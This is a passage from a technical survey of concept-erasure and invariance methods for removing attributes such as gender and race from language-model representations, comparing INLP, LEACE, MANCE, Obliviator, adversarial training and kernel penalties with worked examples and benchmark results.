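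*Information-Consistent Language Model Recommendations through Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2025) applies the same idea to gender, which Irpan and colleagues didn't test. It trains a small Llama 3 model with reinforcement learning to give similar job and course recommendations for prompts that differ only in gender references, and reports more consistent answers.

Applying this method to gender is not straightforward, because neither the "he" prompt nor the "she" prompt is the clean version. If the model is trained to give women the answer it gives men, it will also repeat any mistakes in that answer. The answer to a prompt that doesn't mention gender is a better target, provided it is a good answer. Irpan and colleagues warn that their method can also make a model consistently unsafe, and they used only prompts that the model already handled properly.

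Consistent answers don't imply that the representation has lost the attribute either. In one of Irpan and colleagues' models, output matching increased the distance between the internal vectors for the two prompts, even though the answers became more alike. Activation matching acts on the vectors directly, but training became unstable when they applied it to every word, so they matched only the words after the last difference between the prompts. In a biography with pronouns throughout, that might be only the final few words.

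A model may also learn to ignore too much, a risk Irpan and colleagues raise for their own method. This matters for gender because the right answer sometimes depends on it. For example, a chatbot trained to answer men and women alike should still take a patient's sex into account when asked about the causes of abdominal pain.

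## Fitting one eraser and applying it without labels

Training on pairs can stop a model's predictions from depending on gender while its representations still encode it. An eraser changes the representations themselves and requires attribute labels only when it is fitted.

The simplest erasers are linear, meaning they multiply each vector by a fixed matrix. An example with two coordinates, x₁ and x₂, shows how the main linear methods differ. Each coordinate has mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.6. Only x₁ covaries with gender, because men and women have the same mean x₂.

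### Removing one direction after another

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which works in rounds:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict Z from the vectors. Its weights form a vector w.
2. Subtract from each vector its component along w, (w·x)w/‖w‖². The classifier now gives everyone the same score.
3. Train a new classifier on the projected vectors, and repeat until no classifier does better than guessing the most common value.

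Directions from different rounds are at right angles to each other, so the whole sequence amounts to a single projection matrix.

INLP improved on the 2016 method of Bolukbasi and colleagues by learning its directions from data. Ravfogel and colleagues compared the two approaches by removing ten directions from word vectors. When they defined the directions with hand-picked word pairs such as "she" and "he", a linear classifier could still separate male-associated from female-associated words with 80.7% accuracy. With ten learned directions, accuracy was 54.4%, and after 35 rounds it was 49.3%.

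BERT's 768-coordinate vectors for biographies needed far more rounds. Ravfogel and colleagues used 300 classifiers, each trained on people from a single randomly chosen profession. The true-positive-rate gap fell from 0.184 to 0.095, but profession accuracy also fell, from 80.9% to 75.2%.

Some of that damage may be unnecessary, because INLP can remove more directions than it needs to, as Ravfogel and colleagues prove in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*. In the two-coordinate example, the best linear regression of gender on x₁ and x₂ has weights proportional to (1, −0.6). The weight on x₂ is negative because subtracting 0.6x₂ cancels some of the variation in x₁ that is unrelated to gender.

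INLP therefore removes the direction (1, −0.6) and keeps (0.6, 1). But (0.6, 1) contains part of x₁, so it still predicts gender, and another round removes it too. Together the two rounds erase the whole vector, although deleting x₁ alone would have been enough.

### Finding the right direction at once

R-LACE, the alternative that Ravfogel and colleagues proposed in 2022, fixes the number of directions to remove. It then looks for the projection P that makes even the best linear predictor as bad as possible:

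min over θ, max over P, of Σᵢ loss(zᵢ, θᵀPxᵢ)

Here θ contains the predictor's weights. If the predictor is a linear regression, the problem has a closed-form solution, which removes the direction of the covariance between X and Z. In the example, this direction is (1, 0), so R-LACE deletes x₁ and keeps x₂.

Ravfogel and colleagues found no such formula for logistic regression, so R-LACE alternates between a gradient step that improves the predictor and one that changes P to make the predictor worse. The search is difficult because the average of two projection matrices is usually not a projection, so R-LACE allows such averages until the search ends. It needs to remove few directions, but the developer has to run an optimisation that only approximates the best solution.

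*Gold Doesn't Always Glitter* (Shao, Ziser and Cohen, 2022) introduced spectral attribute removal (SAL), which needs no predictor. SAL uses the covariance matrix Σ_XZ to find the few directions that covary most with Z, then deletes them. The last step of AMSAL does the same, but without true labels. In the example, SAL turns (2, 1) into (0, 1).

Removing every direction that covaries with Z guarantees linear guardedness. When the attribute has two values, the only such direction is the difference between the group averages, so SAL is the same as Mean Projection, as *LEACE* points out. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022), which introduced Mean Projection, found that one projection protected word vectors against linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP, and changed the nearest neighbours of fewer words. But INLP did better on a test of stereotyped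 word associations.

Shao and colleagues found that, on BERT's vectors for biographies, SAL lowered profession accuracy only from 80% to 78% and reduced the gap from 0.21 to 0.09. INLP reduced the gap further, to 0.06, but lowered accuracy to 69%. Fitting took 0.35 seconds for SAL and 35 minutes for INLP.

SAL achieved this by removing two directions. Removing one reduced the gap only to 0.17, although in theory one is enough for two genders. This is possibly because Shao and colleagues did not first subtract the overall average from the vectors, in which case the top direction would mostly capture that average.

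SAL also needs fewer attribute labels. In a test on 100,000 tweets with race labels for only 5,000, sentiment accuracy stayed at 76% with SAL but fell to 57% with INLP.

### LEACE: whiten, project, unwhiten

SAL achieves linear guardedness but changes the vectors more than necessary. *LEACE* starts from a condition that every linear eraser must meet and derives the smallest change that meets it. An eraser that maps x to Px + b achieves linear guardedness exactly when the covariance between its output and Z, PΣ_XZ, is zero.

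The condition determines which directions P must delete, but not where P sends everything else. SAL and R-LACE use orthogonal projections, which move each vector to the nearest point in one particular subspace. Another subspace may be closer to the vectors on average. LEACE finds the best one in three steps:

1. Whiten the vectors: subtract the average and multiply by W = Σ_XX^(−1/2), where Σ_XX is the covariance matrix of X. The new coordinates are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1.
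2. Project: the covariance with Z is now WΣ_XZ, so remove each vector's component along the columns of this matrix.
3. Unwhiten: multiply by W⁻¹ and add the average back.

As a single formula, with Π for the orthogonal projection onto the columns of WΣ_XZ, this is:

r(x) = x − W⁻¹ΠW(x − E[X])

If some coordinates of X are redundant, W has no ordinary inverse and LEACE uses a pseudo-inverse.

No linear eraser that meets the condition changes the vectors less than LEACE does. The whitened vector splits into two uncorrelated parts, one that LEACE deletes and one that it keeps. Any eraser that meets the condition sends the deleted part to zero, so its output depends only on the kept part. The closest linear approximation to X from the kept part is the regression of X on that part, which is what unwhitening computes. This regression is the best linear approximation for every coordinate at once,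 so LEACE is optimal whatever weight each coordinate gets.

In the example, the vector (2, 1) changes as follows:

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Start | (2, 1) |
| Whiten | (1.98, 0.40) |
| Remove the component along (3, −1) | (0.32, 0.95) |
| Unwhiten | (0.6, 1) |

LEACE maps (x₁, x₂) to (0.6x₂, x₂), replacing x₁ with its best linear prediction from x₂. The orthogonal projection replaces x₁ with 0, giving (0, x₂). The average squared change is 0.64 for LEACE and 1 for the orthogonal projection, but LEACE moves some individual vectors further. For example, LEACE changes (0, 1) to (0.6, 1), while the orthogonal projection leaves it unchanged.

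Both results contain the same information, x₂, so a linear classifier refitted on the edited vectors can do equally well with either, as long as no penalty restricts its weights. LEACE's advantage matters when an existing classifier, or the remaining layers of a network, must process the edited vectors.

On BERT's vectors for biographies, LEACE was the only method compared in its paper that reduced a linear gender probe to chance accuracy with a small edit. R-LACE came close, but INLP did not. LEACE also reduced the correlation between the gender gap in the classifier's errors for a profession and that profession's share of women from 0.867 to 0.392, so the errors were less closely tied to existing imbalances.

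The guarantee applies only to the data used for fitting, because LEACE estimates the averages and covariances from that sample. He and colleagues note that a fully trained logistic probe must give everyone in that sample the same score. A developer therefore learns nothing about new data from this test and has to use vectors that were not used for fitting.

### Why a fixed eraser can't add information

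Unlike Oracle LEACE, a fixed eraser r uses only X. Applying r and then any probe that predicts Z from r(X) is therefore one way of predicting Z from X, so the best possible predictor can't do better on r(X) than on X.

The edited representation r(X) cannot contain more information about Z than X does. This is the data processing inequality, I(r(X); Z) ≤ I(X; Z), where I denotes mutual information. The best possible predictor of Z therefore cannot do better on r(X) than on X, but a particular probe could still improve if the edit made existing information easier to use.

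Linear erasers offer little opportunity for this. A linear probe applied after a linear eraser is still a linear function of X, and a neural network can absorb the eraser into its first layer. Any rule that either can express on the edited vectors, it could already express on the originals, although training might find the rule more easily after the edit.

### What linear erasers leave behind

Linear erasers equalise the groups' averages, but a neural network can also use differences in the spread and shape of their distributions. After 35 rounds of INLP on word vectors, a small neural network still predicted gender with 85.0% accuracy. Shao and colleagues removed up to 30 directions with SAL, but nonlinear classifiers could still predict gender.

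In *MANCE*, Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026) tested erasure on 13 language models with 0.5 to 27 billion parameters. They erased gender from each model's middle-layer vectors for biographies, sycophancy (agreeing with users to please them) from those for answers, and safety labels from those for pairs of responses. They then trained a new neural probe on the edited vectors to measure what remained. The table gives the probe's average accuracy, including after a second edit that removes the two directions in which the groups' covariance matrices differ most.

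| Attribute | Majority guess | After LEACE | After LEACE and the covariance edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 53.9% | 74.3% | 68.7% |
| Sycophancy | 56.0% | 69.3% | 56.3% |
| Safety | 51.0% | 73.2% | 62.5% |

For sycophancy, differences in spread explain nearly all the leakage that remains after LEACE. Gender is harder to remove because most of its remaining leakage survives the covariance edit.

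Shao and colleagues extended SAL with kernels, functions that measure the similarity of two vectors as if each had many more coordinates, such as products of the original ones. The result, kSAL, removes directions in that larger space. On word vectors, it reduced matching nonlinear classifiers to about chance, but it protects only against the kind of nonlinearity the chosen kernel captures. Because kSAL compares every pair of training examples, they had to limit it to 15,000 biographies, and with one of their two kernels the gap grew from 0.23 to 0.31.

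Iterative gradient-based projection (IGBP), from *Shielded Representations* (2023), replaces INLP's linear classifier with a neural network. The network's score f(x) is positive for one gender and negative for the other. IGBP treats f as roughly linear near each vector and moves the vector to where this approximation gives a score of zero:

x′ = x − f(x)∇f(x)/‖∇f(x)‖²

If f is linear, this is an INLP step. With a neural network, the gradient ∇f(x) differs between vectors, so they move in different directions.

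### Making two distributions match

Instead of defeating one probe after another, an eraser can aim directly for men's and women's vectors to have the same distribution. Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, do this with a linear projection. Their method, LEOPARD, keeps a chosen number of directions in which the two distributions are as similar as possible and deletes the rest. It measures the difference between them with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

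MMD² = average similarity of two men + average similarity of two women − 2 × average similarity of a man and a woman

The similarity of two vectors is exp(−‖x − x′‖²/2σ²), which is 1 when they are identical and approaches 0 as they move apart. The MMD is zero only if the distributions are the same.

Suppose again that half of the men are at +1, half are at −1, and all the women are at 0. Both groups average 0, so a linear eraser would change nothing. With σ = 1, however, the average similarity is 0.568 for two men, 1 for two women and 0.607 for a man and a woman. MMD² is then 0.568 + 1 − 2 × 0.607, or about 0.35.

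LEOPARD reduces the MMD by gradient descent on a matrix U with one column for each direction it keeps. The projection is P = UUᵀ, and a penalty on ‖UᵀU − I‖² keeps P close to an orthogonal projection. After training, LEOPARD replaces P with the nearest orthogonal projection. Training may leave some difference between the averages, so Saillenfest and Lemberger also tested a version that first applies an orthogonal form of LEACE.

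The experiments used BERT's vectors for biographies. Always guessing the more common gender is correct for 53.5% of these biographies. The baselines are FaRM and KRaM, the neural erasers that Saillenfest later compared with MUtE.

| Method | Directions kept | Gender accuracy of a neural probe | Profession accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 768 | 99.4% | 80.0% |
| FaRM | – | 58.8% | 55.6% |
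| KRaM | – | 56.4% | 51.4% |
| LEOPARD | 10 | 58.8% | 53.4% |
| LEACE, then LEOPARD | 50 | 54.1% | 54.1% |
| LEACE, then LEOPARD | 150 | 55.9% | 65.5% |

Starting with LEACE lets LEOPARD keep more directions, and so more information about professions. A developer who cares more about narrowing the gap than about reducing leakage can keep even more directions. With 350 kept, profession accuracy was 72.7% and the gap fell from 0.156 to 0.104.

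A linear projection can only keep or delete a whole direction, along with any other information in it. This hurt LEOPARD on tweets. With 15 directions left, a probe still predicted race with 57.2% accuracy, and sentiment accuracy had fallen to 70.2%. FaRM and KRaM both did better, at 53.7% and 73.9%.

The encoder e of Simai and colleagues avoids this limit because it is nonlinear. They train it together with their label-aware decoder d, using this loss:

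‖X − d(e(X), Z)‖² + λ × dependence between e(X) and Z

The decoder already has the person's gender, so the encoder can discard gender without making the reconstruction worse.

After this edit, a probe predicted gender correctly from BERT's vectors for biographies about 56% of the time, and profession accuracy was about 74%. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) had introduced Obliviator, an eraser designed to remove nonlinear dependence gradually. At the same gender accuracy, Obliviator's profession accuracy was only 56% without profession labels and 61% with them.

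Simai and colleagues' theoretical guarantee is weaker than these results might suggest. It assumes that everything else in the vector is independent of gender, which is false when gender correlates with profession. The guarantee also describes an ideal solution that training on a finite sample may not reach.

### Small steps within the natural data

MANCE, the method that Avitan and colleagues propose, also uses a neural probe's gradient but restricts where each vector can go. They assume that vectors from real inputs lie near a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the full space. In their sycophancy data, the surface had an estimated 34 to 53 dimensions, while the vectors had hundreds or thousands of coordinates. An edit that leaves the surface may damage other information, so MANCE tries to stay on it:

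1. Train a neural network to predict Z from the current vectors.
2. For each vector, find its nearest neighbours among the original, unedited vectors, and compute the main directions in which those neighbours vary.
3. Take the gradient of the network's prediction at that vector and keep only the part that lies along these local directions. Give more weight to directions in which the neighbours vary more.
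4. Subtract a multiple of the vector's component along the resulting direction. The move can be at most 10% of the average distance to the neighbours.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for 60 rounds, training a new network every eight rounds.

The strongest version, MANCE++, starts with LEACE and the covariance edit, so the gradual steps only have to remove what those miss.

Avitan and colleagues tested how much each method erases without damaging a control task. The control tasks were profession for gender, answer preference for sycophancy, and helpfulness for safety. Combining 13 models with these three attributes gave 39 settings. The table shows results when control-task accuracy may fall by at most 3 points. "At chance" means within half a point of the majority guess.

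| Method | Settings within the limit | Average leakage, in points | Settings at chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEACE | 39 | 18.6 | 5 |
| LEACE and the covariance edit | 38 | 8.9 | 16 |
| INLP | 39 | 13.8 | 7 |
| IGBP | 38 | 9.4 | 4 |
| Obliviator | 39 | 4.0 | 13 |
| MANCE | 39 | 2.0 | 20 |
| MANCE++ | 37 | 0.0 | 32 |

The difference was largest for gender, which is hard to separate from profession. With a 5-point limit, MANCE++ reached chance on 12 of the 13 models and Obliviator on none. With a 1-point limit, MANCE++ did so on only three, so removing gender completely usually reduced profession accuracy somewhat.

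Two features of the test favour MANCE++. Methods that work in rounds produce a series of edits, and Avitan and colleagues picked the best one using the same test data on which they reported results. LEACE produces only one edit, so it could not benefit from this selection. The probe that measured leakage was also small and trained for at most 200 steps, so a stronger one might still find the attribute.

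To test whether the local directions matter, Avitan and colleagues ran a version of MANCE++ that follows the full gradient instead. It leaked 9.8 points on average and stayed within the 3-point limit in only 30 settings. This supports staying near natural data, but the altered version also replaced the separate limit for each vector with one fixed step size, so either change could have caused the worse result.

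### Averages that leave out the hard cases

Avitan and colleagues leave a setting out of a method's average if all of the method's edits there exceed the damage limit, because the method then has no result to report. This can make a method look better than it is. Suppose method A stays within the limit in four settings, with leakages of 0, 0, 10 and 10 points. Method B also reaches 0 in the first two but exceeds the limit in the others. A's average is 5 and B's is 0, although B did no better than A in any setting.

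Obliviator's results show how much this can matter. Avitan and colleagues give a second comparison, in which Obliviator stays within the 3-point limit in only 13 of the 39 settings and leaks nothing. They do not reconcile it with the one above. Obliviator also reached chance in 13 settings, so the second comparison may have counted only those.

The problem is clearest in Avitan and colleagues' tests on celebrity photos from CelebA. They erased each of the 40 labelled attributes in turn from the vectors of CLIP, an image encoder. As controls, they used the five other attributes that correlated most with the erased one, which for "Male" included wearing lipstick and heavy make-up. The table gives results with the average loss of accuracy across the controls limited to 1 point and to 3 points.

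| Method | Limit | Attributes within the limit | Average leakage, in points | Attributes at chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEACE | 1 point | 20 | 3.9 | 11 |
| LEACE | 3 points | 37 | 6.2 | 16 |
| INLP | 1 point | 40 | 5.8 | 26 |
| INLP | 3 points | 40 | 5.6 | 26 |
| Obliviator | 1 point | 2 | 0.0 | 2 |
| Obliviator | 3 points | 15 | 0.0 | 15 |
| MANCE | 1 point | 40 | 4.3 | 23 |
| MANCE | 3 points | 40 | 2.9 | 30 |
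| MANCE++ | 1 point | 19 | 0.5 | 15 |
| MANCE++ | 3 points | 34 | 2.6 | 28 |

LEACE makes the same edit whatever the limit. Its average leakage rises from 3.9 to 6.2 points under the looser limit only because the average then includes harder attributes. MANCE++ shows the same pattern.

Counting how many of the 40 attributes are at chance avoids this distortion and changes the ranking. With a 1-point limit, INLP succeeds on 26 attributes and MANCE++ on 15. With a 3-point limit, plain MANCE succeeds on 30, slightly more than MANCE++. These differences are uncertain because each test used only 300 images, so one image changes accuracy by a third of a point.

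MANCE++ did much better when the controls were instead the five attributes least correlated with the erased one. With a 3-point limit, it reached chance on 39 of the 40, compared with 26 for INLP and 29 for Obliviator.

### Running times

Avitan and colleagues also timed each method on one task, erasing gender from the vectors of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, using a single NVIDIA B200 GPU.

| Method | Time to fit and apply |
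|---|---|
| LEACE | 3.7 seconds |
| LEACE and the covariance edit | 7.3 seconds |
| Obliviator and IGBP | 20–24 seconds |
| INLP | 287 seconds |
| MANCE, with or without the preliminary edits | 459–475 seconds |

Computing the local directions takes about half of MANCE's time. Moving data between processors takes much of the rest, though a better implementation could reduce this.

Eight minutes matters little if a developer only has to edit a fixed dataset once, but a system that receives new inputs has to edit each one. LEACE does this with one matrix multiplication per vector, whereas MANCE has to search the original vectors for the new vector's neighbours each time. An operator using MANCE must therefore keep the originals, and anyone who gains access to them can still recover the attribute.

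## Training the encoder to be invariant across the distribution

Invariance training changes the encoder itself by penalising dependence between X and Z, whereas a fitted eraser edits vectors after the encoder has computed them. The main invariance methods differ in how they measure dependence. Adversarial training uses a second network trained to predict the attribute, while kernel penalties calculate the dependence directly from each batch of data.

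### Training against an adversary

Adversarial training uses three networks. The encoder turns a biography into a representation X, the task head c predicts the profession from X, and the adversary a predicts the gender from X. Their objectives conflict:

- The adversary minimises L(a(X), Z).
- The encoder and the task head minimise L(c(X), Y) − λL(a(X), Z).

L is the cross-entropy loss, which is small when a prediction is confident and correct. A larger λ puts more weight on hiding gender relative to predicting professions.

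Elazar and Goldberg trained all three networks together with a gradient-reversal layer, which sits between the encoder and the adversary. On the forward pass, the layer leaves X unchanged. On the backward pass, it multiplies the adversary's gradient by −λ before the gradient reaches the encoder. One training step looks like this:

```
draw a batch of biographies with professions Y and genders Z
X = encoder(biographies)
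task_loss = L(task_head(X), Y)
adv_loss  = L(adversary(X), Z)

g_task = gradient of task_loss with respect to X
g_adv  = gradient of adv_loss with respect to X

update the task head to lower task_loss
update the adversary to lower adv_loss
update the encoder by backpropagating g_task − λ · g_adv
```

Suppose X is a single number and the adversary's estimate of the probability that the subject is a woman is 1/(1 + e^(−2X)). For a woman at X = 1, the estimate is 0.88 and the gradient of the adversary's loss with respect to X is −0.24. An ordinary training step would increase X and make her gender easier to predict. With λ = 1, the reversal layer changes the gradient to +0.24, so the step decreases X and moves her representation towards the men's.

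The reversed gradient keeps pushing a woman's X lower even after the adversary misclassifies her as a man. At X = −1, the gradient has grown to 1.76. The adversary then has to learn that low values now indicate women. Its accuracy can therefore be at chance because it lags behind the encoder, even though X still reveals gender.

Developers can help the adversary keep up with the encoder by training it faster. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) uses a separate optimiser for the adversary, with a learning rate five times the encoder's.

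### Attributes that survive the adversary

Elazar and Goldberg checked the result by freezing the trained encoder and training a new probe with the same architecture as the adversary. The adversary's accuracy was around chance (50%), but the probe did better in all four tests. In three of them, the task was to predict whether a tweet mentioned another user.

| Task | Attribute | Leakage without an adversary | Leakage with an adversary |
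|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Race | 14.5 points | 6.0 points |
| Mentions | Race | 21.5 points | 13.1 points |
| Mentions | Gender | 10.1 points | 8.5 points |
| Mentions | Age | 9.4 points | 7.3 points |

Probes recovered the attributes even from the tweets used to train the encoder and adversary, with accuracies between 58.1% and 64.3%, so a failure to generalize to new tweets doesn't fully explain why the attributes remained. On 166,000 new tweets, a probe predicted race with 59.7% accuracy, more than the 56.0% on the original test data.

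Strengthening the adversary reduced leakage only in some settings. Using five adversaries with different random starts reduced the leakage of race in the sentiment task from 6.0 to 4.8 points, but using two increased it to 7.4. With ten, the encoder never learned the task. Raising λ to 5 left sentiment accuracy at 50%, which is chance level.

Barrett, Kementchedjhieva, Elazar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited*, questioned how much this leakage matters. They repeated the gender and age experiments, then tested the trained probes on other data without retraining them. The table shows the probes' accuracy, where 50% is chance.

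| Test data | Age, no adversary | Age, adversary | Gender, no adversary | Gender, adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New authors from the same collection | 67.9% | 53.5% | 56.8% | 53.7% |
| Tweets by 100 other authors | – | – | 50.9% | 52.6% |
| Blogs | 50.6% | 55.1% | 50.9% | 50.0% |
| Hotel reviews | 51.0% | 50.3% | 50.4% | 49.3% |
| Other social media | 50.3% | 50.2% | 50.3% | 48.3% |

The probes mostly failed on data from outside the original collection, even with encoders trained without an adversary. Barrett and colleagues concluded that the probes had learned accidental patterns in one sample, and that these patterns would not bias decisions about new people. They did not dispute that adversarial removal can fail, and they did not test race, for which the leakage had carried over to new tweets from the same source.

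Their test also does not rule out a privacy risk. They applied an existing probe to new data, but someone who has labelled vectors from the new data can train a new probe on them. The hospitals sharing X-ray vectors would have to guard against these newly trained probes.

Later studies also found that attributes can remain recoverable after adversarial training. In *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (2026), a classifier trained after gradient reversal could still recover the attributes. In *Causally Disentangled Contrastive Learning for Multilingual Speaker Embeddings* (2026), gradient reversal made gender harder to predict from voice recordings, especially for linear probes, but had little effect on age and accent. *Vectors Are Not Neutral* (2026) reports less gender leakage from the one representation that the adversary targeted in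 a summarising model, but gender could still be predicted from it with above-chance accuracy.

*EMO-Debias* (2025) describes a refinement of training with several adversaries. It uses three, and adds a penalty that pushes their internal representations to be closer to orthogonal, so that each detects different traces of gender.

Adversarial training can still be useful alongside other measures. *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment* (Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys, 2026) used 24,000 synthetic CVs whose suitability scores were deliberately biased by gender. A classifier predicted gender from nine kinds of text embedding with 97–99.5% accuracy. Its accuracy was 75–80% on the dataset's second version of each biography, which leaves out names, pronouns and titles. Adversarial training with gradient reversal made the predicted suitability scores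 fairer mainly when those words were still present. The paper therefore recommends it as a supplement to deleting gender words, not a replacement.

### Penalising the difference between groups directly

A kernel penalty needs no second network, so nothing can fall behind the encoder. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which LEOPARD also uses, compares the average similarity within each gender with the average similarity between genders. Veitch and colleagues add it to the ordinary training loss in one of two forms:

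- Marginal penalty: λ × MMD(predictions for men, predictions for women)
- Conditional penalty: λ × the sum over professions y of MMD(predictions for men in y, predictions for women in y)

The marginal penalty pushes the classifier towards demographic parity, and the conditional penalty towards equalised odds. In the earlier invented example, 90% of the men and 10% of the women are surgeons, and the rest are nurses. A perfect classifier outputs 1 for surgeons and 0 for nurses. With σ = 1 in the similarity formula, its squared MMD between all men and all women is 0.50, so the marginal penalty would push it to make mistakes. Its conditional penalty is zero, because men and women in the same profession get the same output.

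For counterfactual invariance, the conditional penalty is right when the label causes the text, as in biographies, and the marginal penalty is right when the text causes the label and the label is confounded with the attribute. The marginal penalty is also right, whatever the causal structure, when the aim is to hide the attribute from anyone who sees the vectors. The developer must then apply it to the representations, because Veitch and colleagues' version constrains only the predictions, so X can still encode gender.

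The same choice exists in adversarial training. If the adversary receives the task label (the true profession) along with X, it can predict gender better than from profession alone only if X contains additional information about gender. Training the encoder against that adversary therefore targets independence between X and gender given profession.

The conditional form needs more data in each batch. Veitch and colleagues used batches of 1,024 texts. In a random batch of that size from Bias in Bios, about four biographies would be about rappers, too few to compare male and female rappers reliably. A developer would have to sample rare professions more often or merge some of them.

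### What the matching penalty achieves

Veitch and colleagues first tested the penalties on clothing reviews with an artificial attribute. They added one of two meaningless suffixes to common words such as "the", and selected the reviews so that the suffix correlated with the star rating. They could then swap the suffixes and count how often the predicted rating changed. The rating causes the text, so the conditional penalty should in theory work better.

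The conditional penalty reduced changed predictions to 1.4% with little effect on accuracy. The marginal penalty reduced them to 2.8% at best. A strong enough marginal penalty also made the predicted probabilities stable, but it greatly reduced accuracy.

Their next test used a natural attribute, the review's sentiment. One model predicted whether the product was tagged as clothing, which affects the text, and another predicted whether readers found the review helpful, which depends on the text. They then replaced positive adjectives with negative ones and vice versa. The matching penalty made both models less sensitive to these swaps. On the clothing task, the model was more sensitive with the mismatched marginal penalty than with no penalty.

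The matching penalties also helped when the correlation between sentiment and helpfulness changed. In the training data for the helpfulness task, 30% of positive reviews and 70% of negative ones were helpful. When Veitch and colleagues changed these rates to 80% and 20%, the model without a penalty did worse than chance. Models with the matching penalty did better, though they were somewhat less accurate on data like the training set, where sentiment helped predict helpfulness.

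In a third experiment, the task was to judge whether one sentence contradicts another, and the attribute was the presence of negation words such as "not". The conditional penalty greatly improved worst-group accuracy while only slightly reducing overall accuracy. The marginal penalty brought no improvement. When λ was too large, the model gave the same answer for every input, which reduces the penalty to zero but also reduces worst-group accuracy to zero.

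### Obliviator and the kernel dependence measure

MMD compares two groups at a time. The Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) also covers attributes with many values or continuous ones, such as age. For n people, the usual estimate is:

HSIC = (1/n²) trace(KHLH)

K holds the similarity of every pair of representations, L holds the similarity of every pair of attribute values, and H subtracts the averages. HSIC is large when people with similar attributes also have similar representations. With a suitable similarity function, the true value of HSIC is zero only if X and Z are independent.

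If L is 1 for two people of the same gender and 0 otherwise, then HSIC equals 2p²(1 − p)² × MMD², where p is the share of women. In a balanced dataset, HSIC is one eighth of the squared MMD.

Obliviator, the method of Akbari and colleagues, uses HSIC to erase an attribute from vectors that a language model has already computed. It is therefore a fitted eraser in its use of labels, but it trains new encoders with a dependence penalty. Each round has two steps:

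1. Train a small network on the current vectors. Its loss is the HSIC between its output and gender, minus weighted HSIC terms between its output and the profession, the original vectors and the current vectors.
2. Expand the output into a larger set of nonlinear features, and discard every direction that covaries with gender. Of the remaining directions, keep those that covary most with the profession, the original vectors and the current vectors. They become the input to the next round.

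If V is the network's output, X the original vectors and Xᵢ the vectors at the start of round i, the loss in step 1 is:

HSIC(V, Z) − τ₁HSIC(V, Y) − τ₂HSIC(V, X) − τ₃HSIC(V, Xᵢ)

The weights τ set how much each kind of information matters. A developer without profession labels drops the term with Y and relies on the other two to preserve useful information. Akbari and colleagues keep those two terms even when they have the labels, because HSIC sums many patterns of dependence into one number, and without the other two terms, training might lose the weaker patterns.

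The second step makes the remaining useful information easier for the next network to find. When Akbari and colleagues trained a single network with the same loss but without the rounds, gender accuracy fell at first, then levelled off and oscillated above chance. With a deeper single network, the accuracy of neural probes fell to chance, but a support vector machine still predicted gender with about 80% accuracy.

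Obliviator's rounds also show how much useful information is lost with each further reduction in leakage. The table gives results for tweets represented as vectors from DeepMoji, a model trained to predict emoji. Obliviator used no sentiment labels during erasure. In the skewed data, 80% of happy tweets and 20% of sad ones were in African-American English.

| Probe's accuracy on race | Sentiment accuracy, balanced data | Sentiment accuracy, skewed data |
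|---|---|---|
| Before erasure | 75.4% | 72.4% |
| 75% | 75.3% | 70.4% |
| 65% | 74.8% | 64.1% |
| 55% | 74.5% | 57.8% |

Removing most of the information about race lowered accuracy by less than a point on balanced data, but by almost 15 points on skewed data. Most of the larger drop came after the probe's accuracy had fallen to 75%.

For biographies, Obliviator reduced the true-positive-rate gap from 0.157 to 0.046 with BERT's vectors, and from 0.152 to 0.066 with vectors from DeepSeek, a newer and larger model. Professions were easier to preserve in DeepSeek's vectors, and also in BERT's after fine-tuning it to predict them. At one stage of erasure on the fine-tuned vectors, gender accuracy was about 60% and profession accuracy was still about 85%.

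Akbari and colleagues measured leakage with the best of ten probes, and Obliviator reduced it to chance level. The best earlier method left it 8 points above chance on BERT's ordinary biography vectors and 14 points above on the fine-tuned ones. Obliviator did less well in Avitan and colleagues' later comparison with MANCE.

Two of those earlier methods, FaRM and KRaM, train a network using rate-distortion, which is roughly the number of bits needed to store a set of vectors at a fixed precision and grows as the vectors spread out. FaRM spreads out the vectors within each attribute group, so that people of the same gender no longer cluster together. KRaM replaces the fixed groups with a kernel, a measure of how similar two people's attribute values are, so it can handle continuous attributes. Spreading people out by gender can also scatter people who share a profession, which may explain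 why both methods lost so much profession accuracy in Saillenfest's comparison.

### Equal performance without removing the attribute

Some training objectives aim for a classifier that works for every group and leave the attribute in the representation. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) replaces the average loss with the loss of the worst group:

min over the model's weights, max over groups g, of the average loss in g

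A group is a combination of profession and gender. In the earlier invented dataset of 1,000 biographies, the 50 female surgeons have only 5% of the weight in the average loss. Their 60% accuracy is the lowest of any group, so group DRO focuses on them until another group does worse. This objective doesn't penalize the encoder for representing gender, and the classifier may use gender to improve its predictions for female surgeons.

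Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) works with environments, such as different websites or years, instead of attribute labels. It looks for a classifier that is optimal in every environment at once. The usual approximation multiplies all of the classifier's scores by a number w and penalises any environment in which changing w from 1 would reduce the loss:

Σₑ [Rₑ(f) + λ(dRₑ(w·f)/dw at w = 1)²]

Rₑ is the average loss in environment e. Suppose a meaningless word predicts the correct label in 70% of the texts from one source and 90% from another. A classifier that relies on this word alone and trains on equal amounts of both will be 80% confident. That is too high for the first source and too low for the second, so the derivatives are +0.14 and −0.14, and the penalty is positive in both. If the word were equally reliable in both sources, there would be no penalty.

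Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, tested invariant risk minimization (IRM) on book reviews, news articles and film descriptions. They created shortcuts in three ways, varied their strength between two training environments, and reversed them in the test data. On the reversed data, IRM scored 6.9 to 58.1 points higher than ordinary training across all nine combinations of text and shortcut type. On data like the training set, where the shortcuts still worked, it scored 2.2 to 11.7 points lower than ordinary training.

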